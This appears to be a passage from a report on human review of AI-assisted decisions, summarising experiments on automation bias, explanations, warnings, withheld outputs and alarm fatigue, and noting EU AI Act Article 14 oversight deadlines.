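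In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people received AI advice that was correct in 75% of trials. They overrode 30.5% of it, and about two thirds of the advice they overrode was correct. With one interface, they overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice and 32.2% of the correct advice, a difference of 11.6 points. With another, they overrode 35.4% and 22.6%, a difference of 12.8 points. The second interface made people follow the advice more often, but it hardly improved their ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice.

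A gate that checks for disallowed features, such as race, can flag an output that is correct but relies on one. The reviewer should then decide the case again without considering that feature, and may reach the same result. Most experiments measure only whether the final answer was correct, so they provide indirect evidence about this kind of review.

### Showing the explanation

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. It can lead a radiographer to report a fracture that isn't there because the software flagged one, or to miss a real fracture because the software didn't flag it. Showing which parts of the image the software used is supposed to help people notice such mistakes.

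Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* with 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers. Each judged three X-ray examinations of the arm or hand, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the software, followed by its diagnosis and confidence. The software was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations used. This feedback improved accuracy except when the software was wrong or, among students, when the patient had an abnormality.

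A larger randomised trial, run in 13 US states from April 2022 to January 2023, reached a similar result. In the trial, 457 clinicians diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure in written patient cases. They judged some cases alone, some with a standard AI model and some with a deliberately biased one. About half the clinicians also saw image explanations.

| AI model | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
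|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to the clinicians' unaided accuracy of 73.0%. The biased model's explanations highlighted irrelevant parts of the image, which should have been a reason to distrust it. Yet the explanations recovered only 2.3 points of the lost accuracy (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they could have undone nearly two thirds of the loss or made it slightly worse.

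With this approach, the reviewer has to detect bad reliance, which the gate was supposed to do. People in the dog-breed experiment also struggled to detect it, even after a warning.

### Explanations that mention gender

A highlighted "she" in a biography is obvious, whereas a hospital's mark in a heatmap may be easy to overlook. Schoeffer and colleagues asked 600 people to decide whether each of 14 short biographies described a professor or a teacher. Everyone received the same AI recommendations, eight right and six wrong. All six errors matched gender stereotypes, as the AI labelled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

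One group saw highlighted words related to the job, such as "faculty". Another saw highlighted words associated with gender, including pronouns, and a third saw no explanation. The highlights came from two real models that used different vocabularies but gave the same answers on these biographies.

People who saw the gendered words rated the system as less fair and overrode it more often than people who saw the job-related words. McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* reports a difference in override rates of 4.5 percentage points. However, the extra overrides were no more accurate. The gendered words led people to label more women as professors, whether or not they were, while the job-related words led them to label more men as professors.

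These extra overrides can make results look fairer without making them more accurate. The set contained four female professors, three of whom the AI called teachers, and three female teachers, all of whom it classified correctly. If a person changes one woman in each group from "teacher" to "professor", this corrects the professor's label but misclassifies the teacher. The total stays at six errors, but the error rate for female professors falls from 75% to 50%. The AI made no mistakes about male professors, so the gap in error rates between male and female professors narrows by 25 points.

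By the standard of reliance, every recommendation from the gendered model was suspect, so people had good reason to reconsider all of them. But their answers suggest that they often treated a bad reason as evidence for the opposite answer. A loan officer could make the same mistake by approving every applicant whose denial the gate rejects, even those with several missed payments.

### Protected features and proxies

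Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, compared explanations that named gender with explanations that named a proxy for it. They added an invented gender or university for each borrower to real records of small loans. Some of the universities were women's colleges. They then trained models that were biased against women or graduates of those colleges.

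Each of the 350 participants read ten applications, five from women and five from men, and predicted whether each borrower would repay on time. The model predicted on-time repayment for two of the women and three of the men. Some participants also saw a bar chart of each feature's contribution. Afterwards, the researchers told everyone that the model favoured men. Some people in the university groups also learned which colleges were associated with women. Everyone then judged ten more.

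Compared with people who saw no chart, those who saw one noticed the unfairness more often when it included gender, but not when it included university. Both versions of the chart made decisions less equal, because people who saw them accepted fewer women. One participant who saw the chart wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". The explanation seems to have given people a reason to agree with the model.

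Telling people about the bias helped when they could also see the chart. In the university groups, the ratio of women's to men's acceptance rates rose significantly, while accuracy fell by about one percentage point. Without the chart, the same information didn't significantly change the ratio. People may have needed to know that the model was biased and also to see which application the bias affected.

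That is encouraging for a gate that names the disallowed feature in its message, but the improvement offset only some of the harm the chart did. People who had both the chart and the disclosures did not make significantly more equal decisions than people who had neither. Because the disclosures always came before the second set of applications, practice could also account for part of the change. In every condition, people's decisions were still more equal than the model's.

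Schoeffer and colleagues found smaller gaps when explanations revealed gender, while Goyal and colleagues found larger ones. The studies used different tasks and measures of fairness, so the results don't directly conflict. The displays may also have mattered. Explanations of the gendered model in the biography study highlighted only gendered words, whereas the loan chart also showed reasons that seemed legitimate, such as occupation and loan size, which gave people other grounds for accepting a denial.

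The university result is more relevant to a lender, because the law already keeps race out of the model. A loan officer who sees postcode on a chart of reasons for a denial may not think of race, so the gate's message would have to explain the connection between the two.

### Similar cases instead of feature scores

A reviewer could instead see how the model handled similar people. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) compared such examples with LIME attributions. Each of the 26 participants either predicted incomes or identified professions from biographies. They judged 16 cases alone, then judged the same cases with AI predictions. For half of the cases, they also saw attributions, and for the other half, they saw the two most similar training cases, with the model's prediction and the true answer for each.

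| Task | No AI | AI with attributions | AI with similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

People who saw similar cases did better than people working alone and better than the model, which was right on 62.5% of these cases. The advantage was clearest when the model was wrong and the person's first answer was right. People kept their right answer in 24 of 38 such decisions when they saw similar cases, compared with 13 of 31 when they saw attributions.

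The records also show that people kept their right answer 13 times out of 15 when the model had been wrong about both similar cases, but only 7 times out of 13 when it had been right about both. Two failures on similar people are a simple warning that doesn't require anyone to interpret feature weights.

The study was small, and most participants had experience with machine learning. The improvement over no AI was statistically significant for professions but only marginally so for incomes. Chen and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which attributions worked better than examples. The advantage of examples may depend on the task and on which similar cases people see.

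A shortcut that has worked so far won't show up in a model's past failures. If the model correctly diagnosed two earlier patients from a hospital's mark on their X-rays, those X-rays will make a third diagnosis based on the mark look reliable. Comparisons between groups may be more useful for detecting when a model relies on something it shouldn't. Some participants discounted a prediction when similar cases showed the model treating men and women differently. Lenders and colleagues' gate, IFAC, gives reviewers this kind of comparison.

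Preferences are a poor guide to choosing a display. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026) asked 47 neurosurgeons to rate mock-ups for software that outlines anatomy during surgery. On a five-point scale, maps of the software's certainty averaged 4.18, similar images 3.68 and saliency maps 3.62. The surgeons didn't rank similar images or saliency maps significantly above having no explanation. They made no decisions with the displays, so the ratings don't show which one would have prevented mistakes.

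### Adding a warning

Warnings take less effort to read than explanations, but people may stop noticing them. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study of AI disclaimers, argues that people can stop reading disclaimers that are repeated and standardised. Disclaimers may even increase trust by making a system seem honest about its limits. A flag that appears on only a few outputs carries more information than a disclaimer on every answer, though many false alarms would gradually erode that advantage.

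*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes earlier research in which specific warnings, such as "I'm not sure, but...", made people less likely to accept wrong AI answers. The effect depended on the wording.

One experiment allows a direct comparison between a flag and a withheld output. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Each person saw 80 images on which the model had been unsure enough to defer to a human. They saw only a notice that the model had deferred for 20 images, only its prediction for another 20, both for 20, and neither for the remaining 20.

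The table shows how often people were right. Bondi and colleagues' averages imply the two approximate figures.

| | Not told that the model deferred | Told that the model deferred |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction hidden | 58.4% | 61.9% |
| Prediction shown | About 56% | About 59% |

The bottom-right cell corresponds to a flag and the top-right cell to a gate that withholds the output. The flag improved accuracy by about 2.5 points over showing the prediction alone, and withholding the output improved it by about 5.5 points. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people concentrated harder when they knew an image was difficult.

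Seeing a prediction lowered people's accuracy because wrong predictions hurt more than right ones helped. Without the deferral message, a wrong prediction reduced accuracy by 8.7 points, while a right one increased it by 5.1. People already tended to agree with the model on images it had classified correctly, so a right prediction had less room to help.

The model was right on exactly half of these images, which matters when applying the result to a real gate. If a share q of the outputs sent for review are right, and the two effects stay the same, showing the output helps when

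5.1q > 8.7(1 − q), so q > 63%.

Most of the outputs a gate rejects may be acceptable, as in the lender's example, where precision is 15%. A reviewer could then be more accurate if they see the output. But this calculation covers only accuracy. If the review is meant to reconsider a denial without the influence of postcode, showing the reviewer a score that already includes the postcode penalty could defeat that purpose.

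### Withholding the output

Studies of selective prediction often assume that people who receive no output will decide as they would have without AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians who treat hospital patients. The cases again involved acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or any combination of the three. Each condition has its own standard treatment, so the clinicians made three decisions per patient.

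Every clinician first treated three patients without AI, then six more with a model that scored each condition from 0 to 100. For three of those six patients, the gate would withhold at least one score. One group of clinicians saw every score. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the scores the gate withheld, and still saw the rest.

The next table covers only the conditions for which the gate would withhold the model's score.

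| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| All scores shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Scores withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the scores recovered 5 of the 12 points of lost accuracy. It almost eliminated the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians missed as many needed treatments as they did when they saw the wrong scores. For every 100 conditions that required treatment, they left about 11 more untreated than when they worked without AI. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may be the more harmful error in these patients.

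The accuracy results modestly support premise 4, since 55% is better than 50%. But the confidence intervals overlap widely, and the significance tests compared each AI condition only with unaided work. For a hospital worried mainly about missed treatments, withholding the scores was no better than showing the wrong ones.

One possible reason is that clinicians took a withheld score as a sign that the condition was absent. If the screen shows a high score for heart failure and a deferral for pneumonia, heart failure is also easier to keep in mind. The wildlife study avoided this problem because each image had only one prediction to show or hide. A hospital could try withholding all three scores whenever the gate rejects one, but that would also remove useful scores.

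The gate seemed to help clinicians more if they had experience with AI. Among the 78 who had used a decision-support tool in practice, accuracy fell by 9 points with wrong scores and recovered fully when the gate withheld them. Their rate of missed treatments was then 2 points above its unaided level. Among the other 181, accuracy fell by 12 points and recovered by 3, and the rate of missed treatments stayed 13 points above its unaided level. This suggests that training could help, but the experienced clinicians were also older and more likely to be physicians. The comparison was exploratory, and the study was too small to test the difference properly.

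The gate in this experiment was also far better than a real one would be. The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, a detection rate of 100%. They also withheld some correct predictions to make the gate less perfect. These were about 11% of the predictions withheld, so the gate's precision was about 89%. A real gate would let some wrong predictions through and withhold more correct ones. It would probably help less than this one, unless clinicians responded to it differently.

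### Trust in the outputs that remain

Withholding some outputs can also change how people respond to the others. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied this with 455 people making eight personal-finance decisions. Each person chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their choice. For one group, the AI withheld its advice on two randomly chosen decisions in the middle of the experiment. The researchers told this group that the AI would advise only when its advice was likely to be useful. They measured how often people switched to the recommended option in the last two decisions, when everyone received advice.

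Among people who rated their own financial expertise highly, acceptance was 53% after the AI had withheld advice and 38% when it had always advised. Among everyone else, the rates were 68% and 73%, a difference that could be due to chance. The self-rated experts also found the task less tiring when the AI sometimes stayed silent. However, where the AI stayed silent for one group, it gave the always-advised group two recommendations to choose a different but equally good option. Irritation at that advice may explain some of the difference.

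All the advice in this experiment was sound, so greater acceptance was good. With a real gate, people would extend the same trust to the bad outputs it misses. If loan officers know that the gate has checked every released denial, they may look less carefully for the postcode penalty in those denials.

### Alarm fatigue

People who receive many alerts begin to dismiss them, including the justified ones. Wolczynski and colleagues cite research on clinical software in which large numbers of alerts made clinicians substantially less likely to accept them. They also describe a study of AI tools in radiology, where radiologists in two of three departments found the AI's input so demanding to deal with that they stopped using it.

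In the finance experiment, the self-rated experts became less willing to accept advice over time, even though it was always sound. The decline was smaller when the AI sometimes withheld its advice. Each recommendation that conflicts with a person's own judgement takes effort to evaluate, and a gate's false alarms add to that effort without improving decisions.

Because reviewers tire, they can find more bad decisions when the gate is less sensitive. In the report's first example, the lower threshold sent loan officers 270 denials, 90 of which rested on postcode, and the higher threshold sent 105, 60 of which did. If the officers properly examined half of the 270 cases and 90% of the 105, they would find 45 bad denials with the lower threshold and 54 with the higher one. A lender that measured only the gate's detection rate would wrongly choose the lower threshold.

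Fatigue can also reduce a gate to a flag. If the model's original score is still available, an officer in a hurry could copy it to clear the queue of withheld cases.

### Human oversight in EU law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to interpret an output correctly, to disregard, override or reverse it, and to stay aware of automation bias.

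These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The National Law Review places credit assessment and employment in the first group and medical devices in the second, so a lender's scoring model would have to comply about eight months before a hospital's X-ray software.

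Official standards may eventually specify what counts as adequate oversight. The European Parliament's timeline lists only one published standard for high-risk systems as of October 2026, and it covers quality management. Until a standard for oversight is published, providers have to work out for themselves how to meet Article 14.

The experiments suggest that an override button and a training course are not enough to ensure that reviewers correct a model's errors. The clinicians in the withholding study were free to choose any treatment. Before seeing a deferral, they had to confirm that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" and that they should make their own assessment. They still missed more treatments than when they worked without AI. A provider would have to test its reviewers on cases where the right decision is already known to find out whether they can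 correct the model.
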